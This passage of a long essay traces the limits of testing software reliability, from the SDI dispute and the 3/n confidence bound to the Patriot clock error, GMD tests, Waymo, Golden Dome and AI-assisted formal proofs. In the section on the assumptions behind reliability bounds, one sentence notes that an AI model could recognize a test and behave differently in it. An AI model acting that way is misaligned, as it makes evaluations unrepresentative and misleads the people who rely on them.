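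The timing also suggests that the Soviet collapse helped end the program. SDI continued for almost eight years after Parnas resigned, but for less than a year and a half after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. But Aspin was also partly confirming a change that had already happened. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star Wars'* noted that the new organization closely resembled what SDI had become, with its emphasis on tactical missiles such as Iraq's Scuds.

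The software dispute probably affected what people demanded of the program more than whether it survived. It gave Congress a reason to ask for a settled design and tests of the whole system before paying for deployment. SDIO never met those conditions, and no president had to certify that the system would work in a war. There is less reason to think the dispute shrank the program's goal, because the White House was already talking about strengthening deterrence in January 1985, before Parnas joined the panel.

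## 1993 and after: how much reliability a test can demonstrate

People on both sides of the SDI dispute accepted that testing would justify some confidence in the software, but they had no way to say how much. In 1993, the year the program ended, two papers quantified this for software that has to be extremely reliable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which Butler and Finelli wrote for NASA, covers systems such as aircraft controls. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, covers critical software in general. Both papers examine what testers could conclude in the best case, when the tests are realistic and the software passes all of them.

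### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a program has the same probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent of one another. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a perfect score would be a remarkable piece of luck. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

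p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This 95 percent confidence bound is very close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.299 percent by the exact formula and 0.3 percent by the shortcut. The program may fail much less often than that, but the tests cannot show it. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, an AI model that handles a million requests a day would fail on 3,000 of them.

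About 300 clean tests are enough to put the failure probability below 1 percent. That would be a respectable figure for a missile defense, which might have to fight only one battle. So the number of tests was never the main obstacle for SDI. Three hundred realistic battles would have told Congress a great deal, but nobody could stage even one. (Parnas knew this kind of statistics well. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1990 paper that he wrote with two colleagues for the classical version of the bound.)

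### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can test realistically but would need far too many tests. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

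For a system that runs continuously, the bound after T hours without a failure is 3/T per hour. To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 copies running at once, this would take about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would expect to wait for one failure. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would fail on average once in ten billion hours. The expected wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

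They also considered whether testers could save time by recording how a program improves with each repair and extending the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

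Testing has diminishing returns because testers find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that failed 130 times in testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

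### Even odds of another run

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that software that has run without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent. The chance of another 100 hours is about 91 percent, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9 percent.

To get this result, they assumed that failures happen at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). They also chose a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally likely before the test, however high. A run of t₀ hours without a failure multiplies the plausibility of each rate by e^(−λt₀), which makes high rates much less plausible. Averaging the chance of survival over all rates, weighted by their plausibility after the test, gives t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀.

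This agrees with the 3/n bound, since the same calculation gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀. Software at that limit would have a 5 percent chance of running for another t₀ without failure, while software far below it would almost certainly succeed. The average over all possible failure rates, weighted by their probability, is one half.

The flat prior is pessimistic because it gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was unrealistic and tried more optimistic priors. In one example, an engineer wants even odds, after a 1,000-hour test, that the software will last a million hours. The engineer has to believe before the test that the chance is already about 46 percent, because the test raises it by only about four points.

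### Why several versions help less than hoped

Engineers make very reliable hardware from ordinary parts by running several copies and taking a majority vote. If that worked for software, testers could avoid the long wait. Suppose three teams write versions that each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs them once a second. If the versions fail independently, two will fail on the same run about once in 90 million hours. Testers could check the one-in-a-million figure with three million clean tests of each version, then calculate the system's failure rate by multiplication. But Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the system's chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent an hour. To narrow that range, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

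The best-known test of independence, from 1986, happened to use an anti-missile program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the program separately from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their answers with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

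Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer that rounds its numbers. At least two checked for only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused the mistakes, because an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the results either,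 since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

Versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers never make identical mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.1 percent of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in 10,000.

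*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. On the million inputs, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many had the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they measured the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Programs written by different companies' models therefore had common-cause failures.

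Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That is a worthwhile improvement for software that is now cheap to write, but if the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one.

### What the bounds take for granted

All these bounds hold only if the tests are a fair sample of actual use. If the tests leave out a situation that makes up 1 percent of use, the software could fail every time it arises, so no number of such tests could show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. SDI's testers could not have drawn a fair sample of Soviet attacks. An AI model that recognizes a test and behaves differently in it would also make the sample unfair, even if every question came from real users.

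Testers also have to notice the failures. If their checks catch only half of them, a clean run of n tests supports a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n. Knight and Leveson had a reference program that gave the right answers, but few testers of new systems have one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper after almost twenty years and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought people should therefore now worry more about whether the simulation and the checking are right than about the number of tests.

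Finally, the system has to stay the same. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests restarts at zero after a repair. The engineers may have good reason to think a repair was too small to do harm, but the earlier tests do not support that judgment about the design. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount, and that running the repaired program for a long time seemed to be the only way to be sure it had not.

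### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a long record of real use, which shows how these assumptions hold up in practice. In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied the bound to road deaths. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe as those drivers, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate.

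Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND distance, which is enough only if nobody died. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's main comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it does not directly measure the death rate RAND asked about.

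Waymo's driving record does give good evidence about less severe harm, which happens often enough to count. The company's figures imply about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, they imply about 3 instead of 58. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the crash reports behind them are public. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a separate study that also found fewer crashes. That study counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to luck.

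However, the figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, where the company's trouble in 2026 occurred. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

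The crash record on city streets may be accurate but provide little evidence about safety in freeway construction zones. Crash statistics would not include a car that enters a closed work zone unless it hits something. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the pattern continued despite the company's corrective steps.

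Still, the regulator was in a much better position than anyone certifying a missile defense. It could see the failures as they happened, withdraw the taxis' permission to use freeways while letting them continue on city streets, and demand evidence of a fix before they returned to freeways.

### Evidence from design and experience

Many engineers reply that nobody certifies a system on test counts alone. Waymo, for example, says it does not judge safety by its crash data alone. Before releasing new software, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It then uses the miles driven after release to check that argument.

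Designers can also require less of the software. *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986) proposed starting from the few unacceptable outcomes, such as a hospital monitor giving no alarm when a patient is in danger, and working backward to find every combination of events that could cause them, so that designers can block those paths. This works best when only a few kinds of failure are disastrous and someone can list them in advance. In the 1990s, British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add a separate safety mechanism. About 30,000 tests without a failure can demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000, which is laborious but feasible.

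Aviation regulators mostly judged the software by how carefully its makers had worked. They required good practice and documentation but set no numerical limit for software errors, because they did not trust the available methods of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. The safety record since then supports the engineers. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) described commercial aviation accidents as extremely rare, and said software had contributed to some but investigators had not generally blamed it directly for a disaster. Good practice can evidently produce more reliability than anyone can demonstrate beforehand. But people learned this from many years of flying, and the same study found some software certification schemes "largely ineffective".

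Bayesian methods try to account for such evidence by changing the prior. In the simplest version, a certifier who trusts the design credits the program with some hours of failure-free running that it has not done. With a credit of 10,000 hours, a clean 1,000-hour test gives a 92 percent chance of another 1,000 hours without failure, up from 50 percent with the flat prior. The chance of lasting a million hours is still only about 1 percent. The certifier also has to justify the credit, and a developer's earlier successes provide only limited support. If the certifier began with no opinion of a method and it has worked eight times out of eight, the chance that it will work the ninth time is 9 in 10.

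In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini favored using evidence about design in another way, to judge the probability that a program is perfect. Careful development and proof bear most directly on that probability because they aim to leave no faults at all. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a program has no dangerous fault, and a 10 percent chance that it has one that shows up about once in 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, the probability that it has no such fault rises above 99 percent. But if the possible fault shows up only once in a million hours, the same test leaves the probability at 90 percent. Testing can therefore add much to the design evidence when a fault would show up often, but for very rare faults the certifier depends almost entirely on the design evidence.

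This approach has the advantage that a program with no dangerous faults will not develop one with age, so a high probability of perfection supports confidence over a very long life. But it is hard to know whether that probability should be 90 percent or 60. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had not kept the records that could settle the question, such as how often a supposedly "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false.

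## 1991 to 2026: what happened when missile defenses were used

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. An Army battery of Patriot air defense missiles was protecting the air base there but never fired at the Scud. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error whose effect grew the longer the computer stayed on.

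### A third of a second

When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. It then processes signals only from that area, called the range gate. If the object turns up there, the computer treats it as a Scud and tracks it.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer could keep only 24 bits, so its value for a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095, or less than one part in a million.

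After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million, so the error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. GAO's figures imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second, so the range gate was off by nearly 700 meters.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
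| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials said the system would lose track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours.

The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. On February 11 it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Since the shift was proportional to running time, officials could easily have calculated the 20-hour limit, but they didn't because they assumed that nobody ran a battery that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant.

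The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. It may already have been in Saudi Arabia when the Scud hit, since it arrived there on February 24 according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). Even without it, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

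The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. The error would have done little harm in that role, and a realistic test of that role would probably have missed it. The error became deadly when the Army used the Patriot against faster targets and left it running in one place for days. The Army ran an endurance test only afterward, to look for other problems with long running times.

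The case supports Parnas's view that software becomes reliable through repair in the field. Programmers modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict and released the clock fix five days after the Israeli data arrived. But the fix took another ten days to reach the battery that needed it. That was too slow even for the Gulf War, and a nuclear attack would be over in about half an hour.

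The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, which is how the Army learned about the drift. The lack of records made it hard to judge the Patriot's performance. The Pentagon's first reports were very favorable, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline* cites a later finding by congressional auditors that only 9 percent of the intercept attempts were reliably successful. At the end of 1992, GAO's *Mission-Critical Systems* listed both the Patriot and SDI among military systems with inadequate testing methods.

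### Friendly aircraft in 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had greatly improved the Patriot. It engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably hit all of them. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, the system misidentified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriots shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

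The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the electronic equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, as it had in training exercises. The batteries also worked largely automatically, which makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But in this war Iraq fired few missiles, and many allied planes were in the air.

Allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights with some 60 Patriot units in the region, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a missile. At that scale, a rate of one mistake per million encounters is enough to kill people. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about three million realistic encounters without a mistake to show that the rate was lower.

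At Dhahran the system failed to engage a real missile, and in 2003 it fired at planes it had misidentified as missiles. Designers can make one of these mistakes less likely by changing how readily the system fires, but that usually makes the other more likely. A test record that counts only intercepted missiles leaves out mistaken firings at planes.

### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

Patriots protect fairly small areas against short-range missiles. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only American system designed to protect the whole country against ICBMs, has never been used in combat. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each interceptor is a rocket that releases a "kill vehicle", a small craft that steers itself into a warhead in space. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* describes the fire-control software, which combines data from sensors across 15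 time zones, helps crews plan an engagement and sends target information to the kill vehicle in flight. This software therefore does much of what SDI's battle-management software was supposed to do, but against a far smaller attack.

The Pentagon fielded GMD before finishing its operational testing. In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered an initial defense by 2004, and the Secretary of Defense gave the new Missile Defense Agency special authority to deploy equipment as soon as technologically possible. In 2004 the agency declared the system ready for limited operations, with five interceptors in Alaska.

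The evidence at that point was thin. In the first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target, so the test did not exercise the system's own sensors and battle management. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists five hits in the first seven attempts, all with prototype kill vehicles. In one of the two misses, the kill vehicle's sensor did not cool properly, and in the other, the kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket. Neither failure involved battle-management software.

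Sources disagree on the record since then. The Missile Defense Agency reported 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts as of 2021, and American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) called a December 2023 intercept the program's 13th success, which would make 13 out of 20. But the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) says that interceptors destroyed their targets in only 11 of 20 tests. Both success rates are lower than the overall rate for American missile defenses that work by direct collision, which the agency put at 92 hits in 112 attempts since 2001.

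Operators can make up for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each missile. Suppose North Korea launches ten missiles, and the defense fires four interceptors at each. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of a hit and they fail independently, the defense has about a 96 percent chance of stopping any one missile, but only about a 66 percent chance of stopping all ten. At 65 percent per interceptor, the chance of stopping all ten rises to 86 percent. These figures overstate the defense's chances, because a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the other three.

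Twenty tests also could not establish these hit rates for a real attack, because the Pentagon designed them to succeed. According to the American Physical Society, only two tests used targets that simulated the warheads of ICBM-range missiles. Officials timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. They have never tested the system against several missiles at the same time, and have fired more than one interceptor at a target in only one test.

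The physicists think the Missile Defense Agency has reasons to avoid harder tests. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a failure is embarrassing because the tests are meant to impress adversaries as well as inform engineers. By contrast, the Navy fires about five Trident missiles a year to check that they still work. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the agency disputed the physicists' pessimistic conclusion when the first edition of their report appeared.

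The latest official judgment comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a testing office separate from the agency. Its fiscal year 2025 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, says that GMD has shown it can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures, wording the office had used in an earlier report. It also says that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability "rather than for operational realism", and that tests across the whole missile defense system have not varied the countermeasures and attack sizes enough. The agency did not attempt a live GMD intercept that year, but tracked an ICBM-like target with a new radar in Alaska and simulated the rest.

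GMD has been in service for more than twenty years. In that time, crews have practiced and engineers have been able to replace bad parts, but the system's time in service has added little evidence about how it would perform in a real attack, because there has not been one. Most of the remaining evidence has to come from simulations. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that even the simulations used to test GMD's next interceptor did not fully represent how it would operate.

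### Iran's missiles, 2024 to 2026

Shorter-range defenses have been used far more. Written testimony by Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, lists the main Iranian attacks (Collins 2026). On April 13, 2024, Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel, then the largest combined attack of its kind. On October 1 it fired more than 200 ballistic missiles. It attacked again during a twelve-day war in June 2025 and during the American operation against Iran in March 2026.

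Collins told Congress that Israeli, American and partner forces "defeated" these attacks and saved many lives. In the first attack, only a few ballistic missiles got through, injuring a handful of people. Later results were more mixed. After the October attack, independent analysts counted about 30 impacts in satellite images of a single Israeli air base, Nevatim. In June 2025, Israeli officials put their success rate against ballistic missiles at 80 to 90 percent, and the missiles that got through killed about 30 people.

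Interception rates are hard to compare because Israel does not try to stop missiles it expects to land in open country. A missile that hits a field may count as a failure, a success or neither. Collins said that in the 2026 operation the network was performing "exactly as intended", but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how many missiles the defenders tried to stop and how many they hit.

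DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, was more cautious about the part of the record it could assess. It judged that the Patriot showed "some capability" against a raid when Iran fired a salvo in June 2025 at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar used by American forces. DOT&E also disclosed that it did not have access to the Army's data on the Patriot's performance, so it cannot fully assess what is probably the most heavily used American missile defense.

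However, the coordinating software, C2BMC (command and control, battle management and communications), did well. It let the Navy's Aegis ships, the Army's THAAD batteries and Israeli systems share data, though nobody had designed them all to work together. They could fire at missiles beyond the range of their own radars by using data from other systems' radars. Parnas had argued that such a network would be especially hard to trust, and many people who heard him must have expected it to do worse.

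The repairs were also much faster than in 1991. Collins told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that his agency collected data from every weapon system every day during operations, and that crews changed their tactics within a day of seeing the enemy change its own (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*). Over two years, the agency had sent hundreds of updates to the field for Aegis, THAAD and C2BMC.

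Regional missile defenses have had the long period of use and correction that Parnas thought missile defense software would never get. Programmers had more than five months between the first two Iranian attacks and more than eight between the second and the third. They could fix what went wrong because Israel and the American forces survived each raid. Regional defenses therefore have some of the grounds for trust that the Office of Technology Assessment found missing in SDI, including long use and failures that a country can survive.

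The updates also create a problem, because each one changes the program that produced the good record. DOT&E wrote that the changes to THAAD's hardware and software "should undergo appropriate operational testing". Combat is probably a better test than any the Army could stage, but a battery with new software may face its next attack before anyone has properly tested the change.

### Were the critics wrong?

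Some former skeptics now say they were wrong. Days after the April 2024 attack, the economics writer Noah Smith admitted in Noahpinion's *Why so many of us were wrong about missile defense* that he had long thought missile defense was hopeless. He quoted a 2006 article in which the political writer Matthew Yglesias called the spending "madness" and said the odds of the technology ever working seemed bad. Smith says Yglesias has since acknowledged being wrong about much of this.

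Smith argued that the critics had paid too much attention to rockets and too little to sensors and software. Hitting a missile requires predicting where it will be, and better signal processing has made that much easier. If he is right, software, which seemed the weakest part of missile defense in 1985, did much to make regional defenses succeed.

Smith also blamed the influence of Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who spent decades criticizing missile defenses. Postol was wrong about Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, and the improved Patriot has since shot down advanced Russian missiles in Ukraine. But Smith's list of Postol's mistakes is a little unfair, because it includes the claim that the Patriot stopped almost nothing in 1991. Judging by the auditors' figure of 9 percent, Postol was much closer to the truth than the Pentagon was at the time, though he was wrong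 to expect later systems to do as badly.

The critics who said interceptors could never reliably hit ballistic missiles were wrong, as was anyone who thought large, networked defense software was bound to collapse in battle. The original argument about SDI holds up better, because it concerned a defense that would fight one battle without a realistic rehearsal. Smith himself agreed that nobody would soon have a shield against a major nuclear attack.

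Success against Iranian missiles is some evidence that a new national defense will work, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* goes too far when it says otherwise. The new defense will use some of the same radars, interceptors and software, and combat has shown that they can work together under pressure. But the Iranian missiles were slower than ICBMs, and none of the attacks involved nuclear explosions that could blind the defenders' sensors. A defense against nuclear warheads must also let far fewer through.

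No country has ever had to defend itself against a single massive nuclear attack. Even a perfect record against Iran would not show how the software would behave if it had to track thousands of objects and there were no second raid to prepare for.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense of the whole United States, now called Golden Dome, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and drones. Its director estimates that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035 (Guetlein, 2026, *On Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*). In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), missile defense analyst Tom Karako compared it to SDI because both are "initiatives" that pull together many programs. Congress had set aside about $25 billion for Golden Dome, but Karako said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had put "vanishingly little" of it on contract.

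Officials have described two different goals for the program. General Michael Guetlein told the Senate that it would "deliver a defense that protects every American". Marc Berkowitz, a senior Pentagon official, said at the same hearing that it would complement nuclear deterrence, complicate an adversary's planning and limit damage if deterrence failed. As with SDI, testers cannot say whether the defense is good enough until the government chooses between these goals.

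The software plan also contains an old disagreement. Guetlein's written statement says that all the components "can operate independently", so the Pentagon can replace one without rebuilding the rest. This sounds like the Eastport panel's advice. But when Senator Angus King asked how the system would work, Guetlein contrasted it with overseas defenses that must be able to fight alone. At home, he said, the Pentagon could connect everything and get a better result by sharing data. Both descriptions can be true if each component still works, though less well, without its connections. But testing the components one by one would not show how well the connected system works.

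A group of 11 companies is building the new command-and-control software, which Guetlein described as a "glue layer" that joins older systems through direct connections between computers. He wants a working defense by the summer of 2028, and in April 2026 he told senators that the technology existed and that the greatest challenge was organizational. The critics of 1985 would probably have disagreed, but C2BMC's record gives him a better case than SDI's officials had, at least for small attacks.

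The Pentagon also plans to use artificial intelligence in firing decisions. Guetlein said that it would interpret more sensor data and produce a better fire-control solution, the calculation that guides a weapon to its target. Collins wrote in his testimony that his agency is adding machine learning throughout the system to improve the allocation of weapons, which he called "particularly critical" against large raids arriving in several waves. A learned program might well assign weapons better than fixed rules, but the military has the least experience with the raids where it would matter most, and so the least to train or test it on. Collins told the senators that his agency might still be "a little thin" on expertise in artificial intelligence.

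Collins plans to find problems by testing more often. His agency intends to hold tests at least once a quarter that combine missile flights, ground simulations and cyberattacks and include military crews. Some components have already been tested in live firings. In December 2024 an Aegis system on Guam intercepted a medium-range ballistic missile, and in May 2025 two American destroyers fired interceptors at ballistic targets during a NATO exercise. The Army also scheduled flight tests in New Mexico for 2026, before sending most of Guam's new defenses to the island in 2027 and 2028.

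These exercises can show that equipment from different services works together, and frequent testing will reveal faults sooner than GMD's testing has, at an average of less than one intercept test a year. But GMD's next interceptor will not make its first flight test until 2029, after Golden Dome's target date. Officials also lack a good way to test for the largest attacks. Collins said in April that scaling the existing system to handle large, complex salvos was "a very tough problem".

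The agency had been developing a detailed digital simulation of the entire missile defense system, which would have let testers run such attacks on a computer. It withdrew the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool, and it has recommended that the agency pay for one.

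## 1985 to 2026: whether proof can replace testing

In 1985, Parnas rejected the idea that mathematical proof could replace testing for programs that nobody can test realistically. He gave two reasons. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and missile defense had no specification that anyone could prove a program against. The first objection is now much weaker. The second is about as strong as it was, and it is a bigger obstacle for AI models than for ordinary programs.

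### A proof in two cases

Suppose a program takes two eight-digit numbers, a and b, and has to return the larger. It returns a if a is greater than b, and b otherwise. The specification requires the result to be at least as large as both numbers.

The proof that the program meets this specification has two cases. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which is at least as large as both. Otherwise, b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b. These cases cover every possible pair, so nobody has to test the pairs one by one.

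In a machine-checked proof, every step is in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, no matter who wrote it or whether anyone has read it. That largely answers Parnas's worry about long proofs that only their authors read.

### seL4

A kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the first kernel with a proof of its actual code was Kit, which had only about 300 lines of machine language. In 2009 an Australian group finished a proof for seL4, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly and could be used in real products.

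The group proved that the C code always behaves as its specification requires, which also means it never crashes. According to the group's website, Trustworthy Systems, the proof is 200,000 lines long and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself.

The original seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code. The researchers had to assume that the remaining 1,200 lines of startup code, the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware were correct. A later proof covered the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. seL4 is small partly because its designers left complicated jobs, such as much of memory management, to programs outside the kernel, and the proof does not cover those programs.

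There is some evidence that such proofs keep errors out. The seL4 project cites tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used about six years of processor time looking for programs that the 2011 development version would translate wrongly and found none, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, partly to check code whose correctness the proof assumes.

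### AI-written proofs

seL4 needed about 25 lines of proof for each line of code, which was too much work for most organizations. AI has since made proofs much easier to write. In one benchmark, AI models are given programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and must add the hints that the prover needs. The best score rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent in a later test, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Writing both the program and its proof was harder. On one set of problems in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model succeeded 76 percent of the time in Dafny but only 31 percent in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust.

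By mid-2026 an ordinary coding agent could do much better. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the core of Iris, a framework for proving things about programs that do several things at once. A single Iris proof can take an expert days. The model wrote a proof, the checker returned any errors, and the model tried again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 statements without expert help. It also proved all 318 theorems in an easier collection, where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. However, people had already written the statements for the model to prove.

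Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, started with xv6, an existing small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines, and its programmers had not designed it with proof in mind. With AI agents writing the proofs, the work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated automatically by other tools. That is about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, nearly ten times seL4's ratio. The comparison is a little unfair because this proof also covers the assembly code, the startup code and several user programs, and because the agents wrote long, specialized proofs to make checking faster.

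The researchers found ten errors in the kernel this way. One was a failure to switch on a memory feature that, according to the processor's official description, is off when the machine starts. Nobody had noticed because everyone had tested the kernel on an emulator that starts with the feature on. The proof exposed the mistake because it used the official description. A proof can therefore catch errors that testing misses because the test conditions are unrealistic, and such errors were the critics' main worry about missile defense.

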